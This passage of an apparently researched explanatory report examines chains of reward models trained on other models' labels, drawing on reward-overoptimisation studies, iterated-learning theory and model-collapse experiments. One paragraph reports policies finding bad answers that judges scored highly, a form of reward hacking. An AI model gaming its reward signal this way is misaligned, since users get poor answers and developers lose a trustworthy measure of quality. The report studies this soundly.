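For the smallest proxy, the proposed curve, based on √log M, accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve based on log M accounted for 99.0%, one based on √M for 80.3%, and a straight line in M for 57.1%. The top two are too close to choose between using this proxy alone, but the results for the larger proxies favour √log M. Under either formula, returns diminish very quickly as M grows.

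The fitted curve predicts that going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would bring only about 9% of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000. Repeating that whole improvement would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but it suggests that developers can't gain much more fidelity simply by running the teacher for longer.

Repeating the experiment with sampled instead of deterministic labels reversed 33.6% of them. On average, the gold model had given its preferred answer about a 66% chance of winning, which the deterministic labels recorded as certainty. The gain still followed a similar curve with a slightly looser fit, so the proxies still learned something about the gold model's rankings despite the reversed labels.

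Extra labels from R1 also bring R2 closer only to R1. If R1 ranks A higher where most annotators would choose B, training on more of its labels will make R2 learn the same mistake more reliably. Nor can a developer use extra labels to work out when to stop optimising. Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find each peak, but a developer who wanted to find the peak in human approval would have to ask people.

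### Learning from the teacher's reasoning

Richer labels might help more than additional labels, which bring so little. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It scored answers from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 examples for training the students, which were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

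Some students learned to predict the score directly. Others learned to reproduce the gold-standard judge's reasoning and score, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for getting close to the correct score. A third group had only the reinforcement learning, so they reasoned in writing but never saw the judge's reasoning. The researchers measured each student's agreement with the judge, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They then trained policies with each student and had the judge score the results.

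| Student | What it learned from | Agreement with the gold-standard judge | The policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | Scores | 0.88 | Fell |
| 14 billion | Scores, plus the gold-standard judge's written criteria for each prompt | 0.90 | Fell |
| 8 billion | Scores, while writing its own reasoning | 0.86 | Fell |
| 4 billion | Scores and the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Rose |
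| 8 billion | Scores and the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 0.89 | Rose |

Agreement with the teacher on ordinary answers did not predict what happened in policy training. The 14-billion-parameter student with written criteria agreed most with the teacher, yet its policies lost gold reward, while policies trained with the 4-billion-parameter student gained it. The teacher's reasoning seems to have passed on something that neither its scores nor its criteria contained. More reasoning also helped, as students that learned from shorter versions of it produced weaker policies on average.

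But a high gold score did not always mean a good answer, because some policies found bad answers that the judges, including the gold-standard judge, scored highly. A student can therefore copy its teacher closely enough to make the same scoring errors.

### One link checked against human labels

Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues and Liu and colleagues all measure fidelity to a gold model rather than to people. They treat the gold model as correct by definition, so a student gets credit for copying its mistakes. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, since labels can also fail to match what people want. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

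Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, come closer to testing the link from R1 to R2 against human labels. They split each of six preference datasets, most of them labelled by people, into two halves. They trained a small R1 on the original labels of the first half, then used it to produce soft labels for the second. They trained a larger R2 only on R1's labels. For comparison, they also trained a model of R2's size directly on original labels.

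These are the results for the two helpfulness datasets with human labels. The figures show how often each model picked the answer that people had preferred:

| Dataset | Model family | R1 | R2 | Trained directly on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | Qwen | 75.7% | 72.7% | 79.2% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Llama | 69.5% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Qwen | 71.1% | 71.5% | 71.3% |

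Across all six datasets and both families, R2 trailed the directly trained model by an average of only 1.0 percentage point. The results varied widely, from a loss of 6.5 points to cases where R2 did better. R2 also often outperformed its teacher, which is possible because it started from a stronger base model. Relabelling by a weaker model therefore need not lower agreement with people, at least over one round.

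The researchers also tested the students on datasets they had not trained on, where R2 trailed a model trained on the new dataset's own labels by 6.4 points. A model trained on the old dataset's original labels trailed by 5.2 points, so most of the gap came from the change of dataset and the other 1.2 points came from relabelling.

All these figures measure only which response wins, so they would not show any sharpening. They also depend on how good the teacher is. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) used ArmoRM to label preference pairs and reports that the labels matched the majority choice of human raters in 71.4% of cases. If a student were trained on such labels, more than a quarter of its examples would have the majority's choice marked as the loser.

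## Why a chain of learners moves toward what the learners assume

In the tests by Le and colleagues, one round of relabelling lowered R2's agreement with people by only about one percentage point. Over many rounds, small losses add up if they are all in the same direction. Researchers who study how languages change have a theory of when this happens in iterated learning, where each learner learns from data the previous learner produced. Under certain conditions, a long chain ends up reflecting what its learners assumed before they saw any data, and nothing remains of the data the first learner saw.

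The proof applies to learners that follow the laws of probability exactly. Reward models don't, which affects where a chain ends up and how quickly it gets there.

### Learner, hypothesis, data, next learner

The proof comes from *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007). In its model, each learner sees some data, adopts one hypothesis about what produced it, and uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner. The hypotheses are languages and the data are utterances. In a chain of reward models, a hypothesis would be a set of preferences, and the data would be labelled pairs of answers.

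Each learner starts with a prior, which gives every hypothesis a probability before the learner sees any data. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of it as the amount of evidence a learner would need to adopt a hypothesis. The prior covers everything that makes one hypothesis easier to reach than another, including earlier experience, limited memory and the learning method itself. For a reward model, much of the prior would come from the base model.

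After seeing data d, the learner updates the probability of each hypothesis h by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here P(h) is the prior, P(d | h) is the probability that h would produce these data, and P(d) is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses. The result, P(h | d), is the posterior. A sampling learner draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior. If a hypothesis has a posterior probability of 70%, the learner adopts it 70% of the time.

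The next learner sees only the data the current learner produces, so its hypothesis depends on the current learner's hypothesis and on nothing earlier. This makes the sequence of hypotheses a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The probability of moving from one hypothesis to another is a sum over all possible data sets. Each term is the probability that the current learner produces that data set, multiplied by the probability that the next learner responds to it with the new hypothesis.

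### Why the chain ends at the prior

Imagine thousands of chains running side by side. Suppose that in some generation the share of learners holding each hypothesis happens to equal the prior. The data sets they produce then occur with exactly the frequencies P(d). The share of learners in the next generation who adopt h is

Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = Σ P(d | h) × P(h) = P(h)

where both sums run over all possible data sets. The first step is Bayes' rule. The second works because the probabilities of all the data sets that h could produce add up to 1. The shares have stayed the same, so the prior is a stationary distribution of the chain.

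Standard results about Markov chains show that the shares approach this distribution from any starting point, as long as every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't move between them in a regular cycle. The first condition fails if the data contain no errors and no data set fits more than one hypothesis. Each learner then recovers its predecessor's hypothesis with certainty, so the original hypothesis never changes.

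Griffiths and Kalish also point out that the starting data are a single piece of evidence, while the prior influences the outcome in every generation. They show that the process is mathematically the same as Gibbs sampling, a common statistical method that draws two unknown quantities in turn, each given the current value of the other. Existing results on Gibbs sampling imply that the distance from the prior shrinks geometrically, by roughly the same percentage each generation.

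A chain that has converged can keep switching between hypotheses rather than stay at the most probable one. If the prior gives a hypothesis 30%, learners in a long chain hold it in about 30% of generations. The hypothesis a late learner holds no longer depends on the one the chain started with.

### A worked example

Suppose every pair contains one answer that cites sources and one that does not. Let h1 be the hypothesis that the answer with sources is better, and h2 the hypothesis that the answer without them is better. Each label agrees with the labeller's hypothesis with probability 0.8. The annotators hold h1, but the learners give it a prior probability of 0.3.

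Each learner sees one label. If the label favours the answer with sources, the posterior probability of h1 is

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

If the label favours the other answer, the posterior for h1 is 0.10. A teacher that holds h1 produces the favourable label 80% of the time, so its student adopts h1 with probability 0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.52. If the teacher holds h2, the student adopts h1 with probability 0.20.

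The difference between these two probabilities, 0.32, is the second eigenvalue of the chain. (The first eigenvalue is always 1 and belongs to the stationary distribution.) It measures how strongly a student's hypothesis depends on its teacher's. At 0, the starting point stops mattering after one generation, and at 1 its influence never fades. After n generations, the probability that the learner holds the annotators' hypothesis is

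P(h1) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.32ⁿ

If each learner sees five labels instead of one, the second eigenvalue rises to about 0.79:

| Generations after the annotators | Probability of h1 with one label each | Probability of h1 with five labels each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

With one label each, the third learner is only slightly more likely to match the annotators' view than it would be without any annotators. With 20 labels each, the eigenvalue is about 0.9955, and the chain takes roughly 150 generations to move halfway to the prior. For sampling learners, extra labels slow this movement, but the chain still ends at the prior.

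### Preferences that vary in strength

Reward models can hold a preference more or less strongly, so a second example uses a quantity instead of two rival hypotheses. Suppose each learner estimates how many points citing sources should add to an answer's score. Its prior is a normal distribution with variance τ². It sees m observations of the teacher's value, each with a noise variance of σ². The learner's best estimate is a weighted average:

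estimate = w × (average observation) + (1 − w) × (prior mean)

w = mτ² / (mτ² + σ²)

The weight w is close to 1 when the observations are many or accurate, or when the prior is vague. Each generation multiplies the expected distance between the estimate and the prior mean by w.

If w is 0.9 and the prior mean is 0, a bonus of 1 point among the annotators becomes 0.9 in R1, 0.81 in R2 and 0.73 in R3. After ten generations it is about 0.35.

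Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, analysed this case with one observation per learner, as when people reproduce the width of a drawn fish from memory. They compared learners that sample from the posterior with learners that store its most probable value. On average, both kinds moved toward the prior mean by the same amount, and they differed only in the spread around that average. With no added noise, the estimate moves steadily to the prior mean and stays there, because each learner still discounts what it sees. Making the labels perfectly accurate therefore doesn't stop this drift if students keep treating them as noisy.

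The more observations each learner sees, the more slowly the chain loses the signal. If σ² and τ² are equal, w is m/(m + 1). With nine observations, w is 0.9 and the chain loses half the signal in about seven generations. With 99 observations this takes about 69 generations, and with 9,999 it takes nearly 7,000.

### Learners that choose the most probable hypothesis

Training a reward model produces one set of weights, and no step draws them at random from a posterior. Griffiths and Kalish also study learners that always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, and they note that training a neural network by gradient descent can be interpreted this way. For example, penalising large weights during training has the same effect as a normally distributed prior centred on zero. Reward models resemble these maximising learners more than learners that sample from the posterior,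 and chains of maximising learners generally don't converge to the prior.

In the example with sources, a maximising learner that sees one label adopts whichever hypothesis the label supports, because the posterior for h1 is either 0.63 or 0.10. Whichever hypothesis the teacher holds, the learner adopts the other one 20% of the time. In the long run the chain therefore holds each hypothesis half the time, even though the prior gives h1 only 30%. The same would happen with any prior for h1 between 20% and 80%. Below 20%, one favourable label is not enough to overcome the prior, so the chain moves to h2 in the first generation and stays there.

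The result changes again if some data don't help distinguish the hypotheses. Suppose that in half the pairs both answers cite sources. A maximising learner that gets such a pair can rely only on its prior, so it always adopts h2. The long-run probability of h1 falls to 0.14, less than half its prior probability.

| Learner | Data in each generation | Long-run probability of h1 | Second eigenvalue |
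|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | One label | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Sampling | Five labels | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Maximising | One label | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Maximising | Five labels | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Maximising | One label, uninformative half the time | 0.14 | 0.30 |

Maximising learners can therefore exaggerate a weak prior. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reviews a model of this kind in which the learners slightly favour regular languages over irregular ones. By the end of the chains, regular languages were far more common than the prior would suggest. A very weak preference for regularity led to the same outcome as a fairly strong one, and learners that saw less data exaggerated the preference more. If reward models behave like this, a slight preference in their base model could become a strong one on questions where the labels give little guidance.

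Some learners have almost no prior and match the proportions in their data. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, analyse a chain in which each learner sees ten coin tosses, estimates the chance of heads, and passes ten new tosses generated with that chance to the next learner. If the first learner sees six heads, the average estimate across many chains stays at 60%. But each chain drifts until it reaches all heads or all tails, and then stays there, because a learner that sees no tails will never produce any. The probability of ending at all heads is 60%, the same as the starting share of heads.

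Someone who looked only at the end of such chains might think the learners had a prior in favour of completely biased coins. Cui and Yu therefore recommend starting chains from different points and checking whether they end in the same place. In their tests, GPT-4o-mini's end points depended on the starting point, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did not. The same check would work for reward models. If chains that start from opposing sets of human labels still differ after several links, the original labels still have some influence.

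This kind of drift is slow when datasets are large. Suppose R1 gives one type of answer a 60% chance of winning, and each student trains on 10,000 labels drawn at random from its teacher's probabilities. If every student exactly matches the proportions in its labels, the preference will typically have shifted by only about 1.5 percentage points after ten links.

### How far reward models fit the theory

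According to *An experiment in iterated function learning* by Ferdinand and Zuidema, convergence to the prior requires learners to apply Bayes' rule perfectly, know exactly how the data could have arisen, and sample from the posterior. When any of these conditions fails, the outcome depends on the prior, on what learners assume about the data, and on how they choose a hypothesis. Reward models fail all three conditions, so we can't use the theorem to predict where a real chain of them will end up.

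The general tendency may still hold. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites work showing similar dynamics in learners that train by gradient descent and don't use Bayes' rule. It attributes this to the fact that every learner in these chains learns imperfectly and then imperfectly reproduces what it learned. The Gaussian example also suggests that the difference between sampling and maximising matters less for graded preferences, since the average pull toward the prior is the same for both.

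Training on hard labels violates the condition about knowing how the data arose. The Bradley-Terry loss treats each winner as a random draw, but a teacher that produces hard labels always picks its favourite. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) shows how a mismatch of this general kind can change where a chain ends up. In its example, jurors vote in turn, each seeing the previous juror's vote. Every juror starts out 60% in favour of the plaintiff and treats the previous vote as 90% reliable evidence, although that vote is based on the same trial they all watched. In the long run, 67% of votes go to the plaintiff.

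When one reward model (R2) is trained on another's labels (R1's), the same assumptions could be counted twice. If R1 and R2 share a base model, R1's labels already reflect that base model's assumptions. R2 treats the labels as evidence about people and then adds the same assumptions again.

However, the theory predicts that the annotators' influence will fade very slowly for preferences that many pairs test, because reward models can learn from many labels with little noise. ArmoRM labelled 59,539 pairs for the Skywork collection, far more than the handful of labels in these examples. Soft labels and score gaps are also less noisy than randomly drawn winners. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls learning from score differences "fundamentally noiseless". In the paper's analysis, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n examples, compared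 with 1/√n for sampled preferences. The analysis covers policies that learn from a reward model, but a student reward model that learns from score gaps has the same advantage.

However, the student learns a particular preference only from the labels that bear on it, and few of ArmoRM's pairs were requests for advice. If no pair tests a preference, w is 0 in the Gaussian formula, so after a single link the student's preference is its prior.

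### Prompts and answers from outside the chain

In a chain of reward models, the teacher supplies the labels, but the prompts and answers usually come from somewhere else. In Griffiths and Kalish's model, the situations that people talk about also come from outside the chain, and their proof shows that these situations don't affect where the chain ends. They assume that a language carries no information about which situations will occur, so a learner that sees situations without words learns nothing about the language.

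Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, drop this assumption. In their model, some hypotheses make certain situations more likely than others do. The situations alone then change the probability of a hypothesis from P(h) to P(h | x), where x stands for the situations a learner sees. If Q(x) is how often each set of situations occurs in the world, the chain ends near

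Σ P(h | x) × Q(x)

The chain moves toward the average posterior of a learner that has seen the situations but no labels. The derivation is approximate and assumes that each learner sees a representative sample of situations. In the earlier example, suppose the typical situation is twice as likely under h1 as under h2. Before the learner sees any labels, its probability for h1 rises from 0.30 to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 0.46, so the chain ends near 0.46 instead of 0.30.

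Perfors and Navarro tested the idea with people who learned made-up words for 36 squares of different sizes and shades. Each chain had 20 participants. The final words mainly separated small squares from large ones when the sizes fell into two clusters, and dark from light when the shades did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the final words scored about 0.70 against the squares' actual clusters and less than 0.1 against the alternative grouping. There were only two chains for each arrangement, so the evidence is only suggestive.

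A standard reward model is closer to Griffiths and Kalish's assumption. It predicts which answer in a pair will win, but not which pairs will appear, so in theory an unlabelled pair should give it no information about preferences. The choice of pairs still affects the result, because it determines how many labels bear on each preference and therefore how much the student relies on its prior.

Reward models sometimes influence the choice of pairs too, as when ArmoRM's scores helped determine which ones entered the Skywork collection. When RM-Distiller trains a student to write like its teacher, the student learns from the answers themselves, which is closer to what Perfors and Navarro describe.

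Outside inputs can keep a chain relevant to what users ask about, but they don't contain the annotators' judgements. A chain could end up with preferences that suit the mix of prompts but have little to do with what the annotators wanted, and only new human labels can correct that.

### Chains that mix base models

The theorem assumes that all learners share a prior. Developers often build R2 from a different base model than R1, so the learners in a real chain may have different priors. Navarro and colleagues show that such a chain doesn't end at the average of the priors.

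In one simulation, each learner sees ten sentences, some of which follow a grammatical rule, and produces ten sentences for the next learner. Learners with a weak prior expect 67% of sentences to follow the rule, and learners with a strong prior expect 9%. A chain of only one type ends at the percentage that type expects. When half the learners are of each type, the average expectation is 38%, but the chain ends at 27%.

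The weights from the Gaussian example explain this figure. The weak prior counts as much as three sentences of evidence, so beside ten real sentences it gets 3/13 of the weight, or 23%. The strong prior counts as much as 11 sentences and gets 11/21, or 52%. Averaging 67% and 9% with these weights gives 27%. Learners with the strong prior respond less to what the others produce than learners with the weak prior do.

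More data would increase the imbalance. If each learner saw 1,000 sentences, both priors would have very little weight in any one generation, but the strong prior would have 3.6 times as much as the weak one, up from 2.3 times. The chain would take far longer to settle, and it would settle at about 21.5%, even further from the average.

A small minority of learners can have a large effect. In another simulation, 95% of learners had no preference about the rule and 5% had a strong prior for it. Almost 80% of sentences ended up following the rule, although the learners' average prior for it was only about 52%. When the learners maximised instead of sampling, nearly all sentences followed the rule by the 100th generation.

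The end point of a chain of reward models therefore depends most on the models that move least from their initial preferences. A model might move little because its training strongly penalises large changes, or because few of its labels concern the relevant preference. Using varied base models does not guarantee a balanced result, since one model that changes little and appears regularly in the chain could outweigh several that change more.

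Known chains have only a few links, so they stop long before reaching any end point, and the order of the models matters. If w is 0.9 at every link from H to R3, R3's preference is made up of

72.9% annotators + 8.1% R1's prior + 9% R2's prior + 10% R3's prior

If the three models share a base model, the 27.1% that comes from priors all shifts the result in the same direction. If their base models differ, some of the shifts may cancel out. The last model's prior has slightly more influence than the others because no later learner dilutes it.

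Developers also combine labels from several teachers within one link, as the Skywork collection does with ArmoRM, GPT-4 and people. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) studied the effect of having several teachers on learners that share a prior and sample from the posterior. The learners chose between two languages, one of which had a prior probability of 60%. When each learner heard three utterances from a single teacher, the share of the population speaking the favoured language settled at 60%. When each utterance could come from a different teacher, about 98% of the population ended up with the same language. This was the favoured language if at least about 45% of the population spoke it at the start, and the other language if fewer did.

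This happens because the learners assume that all their data come from one language. Each utterance has a 5% chance of error, so if two utterances point to one language and one points to the other, the evidence favours the majority by 19 to 1. The majority therefore grows in every generation, and more data make the effect stronger. Smith suggests that learners might avoid this effect if they recognised that their data came from several sources.

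A reward model can avoid choosing one side so completely by matching the proportions in its labels. But if a developer takes a majority vote among several teachers, the labels will again exaggerate the more common preference. Suppose three teachers each choose A independently with probability 60%. The majority will choose A 64.8% of the time. If three students learn that proportion and vote the same way, the figure rises to about 72%, and another round raises it to 80%. Training each student on the share of votes instead would keep the figure at 60%.

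## Experiments with chains of people and of language models

In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described experiments in which one person reproduced a story or picture from memory, the next person reproduced that version, and so on. He concluded that the versions came to fit what the participants already expected. This conclusion was hard to check because nobody could measure exactly how much a retold story had changed, and Bartlett had not predicted how it would change.

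Later experiments use simpler material and learners whose biases are already known, so they can test the theorem that a chain ends at its learners' prior. The learners are people or general-purpose language models, not reward models, and only some of the language models are trained along the chain.

### People learning a line

In 2007 Griffiths, Kalish and a third psychologist tested the theorem on 288 psychology students. Each student saw a horizontal bar on a screen and had to set a vertical bar to the height that went with it. The student trained on 50 of these pairs, seeing the right height after every attempt, then answered 50 test items without feedback. Those 50 answers became the next student's training pairs. The students never met and did not know that anyone would learn from their answers.

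The first student in each chain learned one of four relations: a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or a random pairing. There were eight chains of nine students for each relation. Earlier experiments had shown that people guess a rising line first and learn it fastest, so the theorem predicts that most chains will end with a rising line. Of the 32 chains, 28 did, usually within a few generations. These included most of the chains that began with a falling line. Three chains ended with a falling line and one never settled, which fits a prior that gives the falling line a small probability.

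Fifty examples did not preserve the original relation, even though two exact points determine a straight line. The students misremembered and misjudged, which added some noise to every answer. A reward model scores the same pair of answers identically every time, so a chain of reward models would probably change more slowly with the same number of examples.

### Categories, and the effect of one more example

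Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006), in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, ran each chain with a single person, using that person's answer in one round to choose the examples for the next. The examples came from eight drawings of amoebae, whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small. A "species" consisted of four of the eight. Participants saw two members of a species and tried to identify it among the 15 possible species containing both. The computer then drew two members of the chosen species for the next round. Each chain ran for ten rounds. In a second experiment, participants saw three members instead of two.

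Psychologists sort these species into six types. The researchers estimated the prior for each type from how often people chose it when other types also fitted the examples:

| Type | What defines the species | Prior, two examples | Prior, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One feature, such as a black nucleus | 69% | 65% |
| II | A combination of two features | 14% | 20% |
| III, IV and V | One feature, with an exception | 14% | 11% |
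| VI | A combination of all three features | 4% | 4% |

The chains moved toward these percentages from all six starting types. The predicted and actual shares of each type over the ten rounds correlated above 0.99 in both experiments. These correlations somewhat overstate how well the theory fits, because the researchers excluded participants who seemed to be answering at random, 48 of 117 in the first experiment and 9 of 73 in the second.

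With two examples, the chains had almost stopped moving after two or three rounds, but with three they were still moving after ten. The estimated priors explain the difference. If the current species is of type VI, two of its members also fit 14 other species, and the participant should choose type VI again only 10% of the time and type I 61% of the time. Three members fit only four other species, none of type I, so the participant should choose type VI again 72% of the time and can reach type I only through another type. In the experiment, these chains did pass through type V first.

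Type VI was more popular than expected, given that earlier studies had found it the hardest to learn. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that their participants found it easier because they could see the examples and all the options at once and didn't have to remember anything. The prior that a chain reveals therefore depends on both the learner and the task.

In a chain of reward models, only a preference that hardly any labels test could change as quickly as the species did.

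### Numbers passed through a fixed model

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used the same method on GPT-4. In one task, they told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, put it in a fresh prompt, and asked again. Only this number passed from one round to the next. GPT-4's weights never changed, so any learning took place within the prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task and treated the last answers as samples from GPT-4's prior.

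Chains about lifespans settled after about 2 rounds, those about cake baking times after 3, film running times after 5, and films' earnings after 11. The most common final answers were close to those from similar chains of people, although the researchers could compare them only by eye from published graphs. The clearest difference was in the reigns of pharaohs, which people overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more accurately.

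Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether a prior found in this way could predict answers to new questions. They asked GPT-4 how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off, given results from two groups of 16 DNA fragments. These chains took seven or eight rounds to settle. When the protein switched the gene off, predictions that used the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.79 with GPT-4's new answers, compared with 0.72 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely, but had a slightly larger typical error. When the protein switched the gene on, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.85, respectively. This is only modest evidence that the chains had found the prior GPT-4 uses.

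In a coin-tossing task, GPT-4's chains ended near all heads or all tails. Cui and Yu showed that such an ending need not reflect a prior. They also found that GPT-4o's chains nearly always ended at all heads, because the model avoided predicting zero heads and so a chain could get stuck only at all heads. On the lifespan task, all six models they tested ended up with similar answers wherever the chain began. The same model can therefore behave like a sampling learner on one question and copy the proportions in its data on another.

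A single number is very weak evidence, so the speed of these chains says little about reward models trained on large sets of labels.

### Text, and the loss of rare cases

Other experiments train a new model at each step. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe what they call model collapse. Generative models trained on their predecessors' output first lose the rare cases in the original data. Later they converge on output that barely resembles that data and often has much less variety.

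Sampling alone can cause the first stage. Suppose a model mentions a topic in one in every 1,000 passages on average. If it writes 1,000 passages, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the topic. A next model that learns only from those passages then gives the topic a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. Shumailov and colleagues also attribute errors to models that cannot represent the data accurately and to training methods that favour some solutions over others. This last source of error is close to the prior in iterated learning.

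The researchers tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each model read the collection in blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced a dataset of the same size to train the next model, and the chain ran for nine generations. Later models were worse than the first at predicting the real articles. They wrote more and more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

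Beam search probably contributed to the loss. The researchers used it to generate the models' text, and it looks for the most probable continuation and discards the others. Hard labels discard a reward model's less favoured answer in much the same way.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people have read too much into such results. They found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In a 2023 version of the Wikipedia experiment, the models' error on real text rose at first, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This is collapse under a definition that counts the appearance of text unlike anything in the original data, but not under one that requires the error to grow without limit. They accept that the loss of rare cases is a real danger.

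Complete collapse can also be very slow. In the simplest mathematical case, each generation fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the previous generation's distribution. The variance eventually shrinks to zero, but with 1,000 samples per generation it typically takes about 700 generations to halve.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many of the experiments delete all earlier data after each generation, which developers have no reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) had already found that collapse does not occur if the original data stay in the training set and synthetic data accumulate alongside them.

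Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) show in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* that models trained only on synthetic data do not always collapse, though *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still calls collapse inevitable in that case. They represent the models as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it, and retrain the learners in repeated rounds. A model that never changes counts as a stable source, even if it is imperfect. A student that learns only from a stable teacher does not collapse, however many rounds there are, and neither does a student of that student. A model that keeps learning only from its own output does collapse, and so does any model that learns from it, even one that also has a stable teacher.

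In these terms, training a reward model R2 once on a frozen model R1's labels does not lead to collapse, although R2 still inherits R1's mistakes. A chain that keeps adding reward models, each trained only on the previous one's labels, is equivalent to a model that learns from its own output.

The prompts and answers used to train a chain of reward models usually come from outside the chain, so rare topics can remain in the data. The labels can still lose rare judgments, such as a minority's preference.

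### Which features of language survive

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* combines the two lines of research by testing predictions from iterated learning on trained models. The researchers used LLaMA-2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters. In each of ten generations, the current model generated 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Only text passed from one generation to the next, and every learner began with the same prior. Of these experiments, this one is closest in design to a chain of reward models that share a base model.

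The models' language became more regular. In a test of 200 English verbs, half of them irregular, the share of regular forms in LLaMA-2's text rose from 62% to 87%. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" lasted until the tenth. German and Turkish also became more regular. Chance could explain the loss of "wrung" but not the appearance of "wringed", so the models' bias toward regular forms must have contributed.

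Rare sentence patterns lost the most variety. The researchers divided 50 patterns into four groups by how common they were. The rarest group kept 32% of its original variety, while the most common kept 88%. Rhetorical questions and sentences such as "It was Mary who left" typically lost half their variety after three or four generations, but simple sentences with a subject, verb and object lasted all ten generations.

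The researchers also scored how systematically the form of a sentence followed its meaning, and used this score for two controls:

| Starting text | Passages kept in each generation | Score at the start | Score after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | All | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Artificial text with no irregular forms | All | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary text | A random 70% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
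| Ordinary text | The best 70%, as rated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.48 |

In the first two rows, very different starting texts led to almost the same score, as expected if the influence of the starting text fades over the generations. In both cases, the score rose for about three generations before falling. In the last two rows, discarding passages at random made no real difference, but selecting them for quality prevented the decline. A feature can therefore persist in a chain if selection from outside the chain keeps favouring text that has it.

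The score peaked after three generations when each generation passed on 50,000 passages, and after one or two when each passed on 5,000. Regularity also depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. The researchers normally used 0.8, which makes likely words even more likely. By the end, 81% of the verb forms were regular at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and 92% were regular at 0.5. So the models became more regular partly because of how they generated text, as well as how they learned from it.

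Preference labels carry much less information than passages of text. A hard label contains at most one bit, so all of ArmoRM's labels in the Skywork collection amount to about 7 kilobytes. The student's prior therefore has to fill in far more. But a set of preferences may be much simpler to learn than a language.

### What the chain loses and what the message loses

All these experiments combine two possible causes of loss, because a message may be too short to hold what the learner knows, or information may be lost when each message is based on the last. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separates these causes using 56 small text games with hidden rules. Models given no information about a game almost always fail, but they usually succeed after reading a statement of its rules that is at most 300 characters long.

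In the basic chain, eight agents each played a game once. Each received a note of up to 300 characters from the previous agent, played, and wrote a note for the next. For comparison, a single agent played eight times and remembered everything. All six models did worse in the chain than as a single agent. By its eighth game, the chain was only at the level the single agent reached after 2.5 to about 4 games.

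Liu then changed one thing at a time. These are the average scores, out of 5, for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where it lost most:

| What each new player has | What the writer of the note could see | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The full record of every game so far | 3.47 |
| The full record of every game so far | No note | 4.29 |
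| Its own memory of every game so far | No note | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played every game, so replacing the player did not lower the score. Condensing the record to 300 characters lowered it by 0.82 points. Writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82, or 70% of the total loss. Rewriting from notes accounted for 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Liu chose these games because their losses were large, so the effect is smaller overall. Across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3.77 with ordinary notes, 4.16 when the writers could see the full record, and 4.41 with its own memory.

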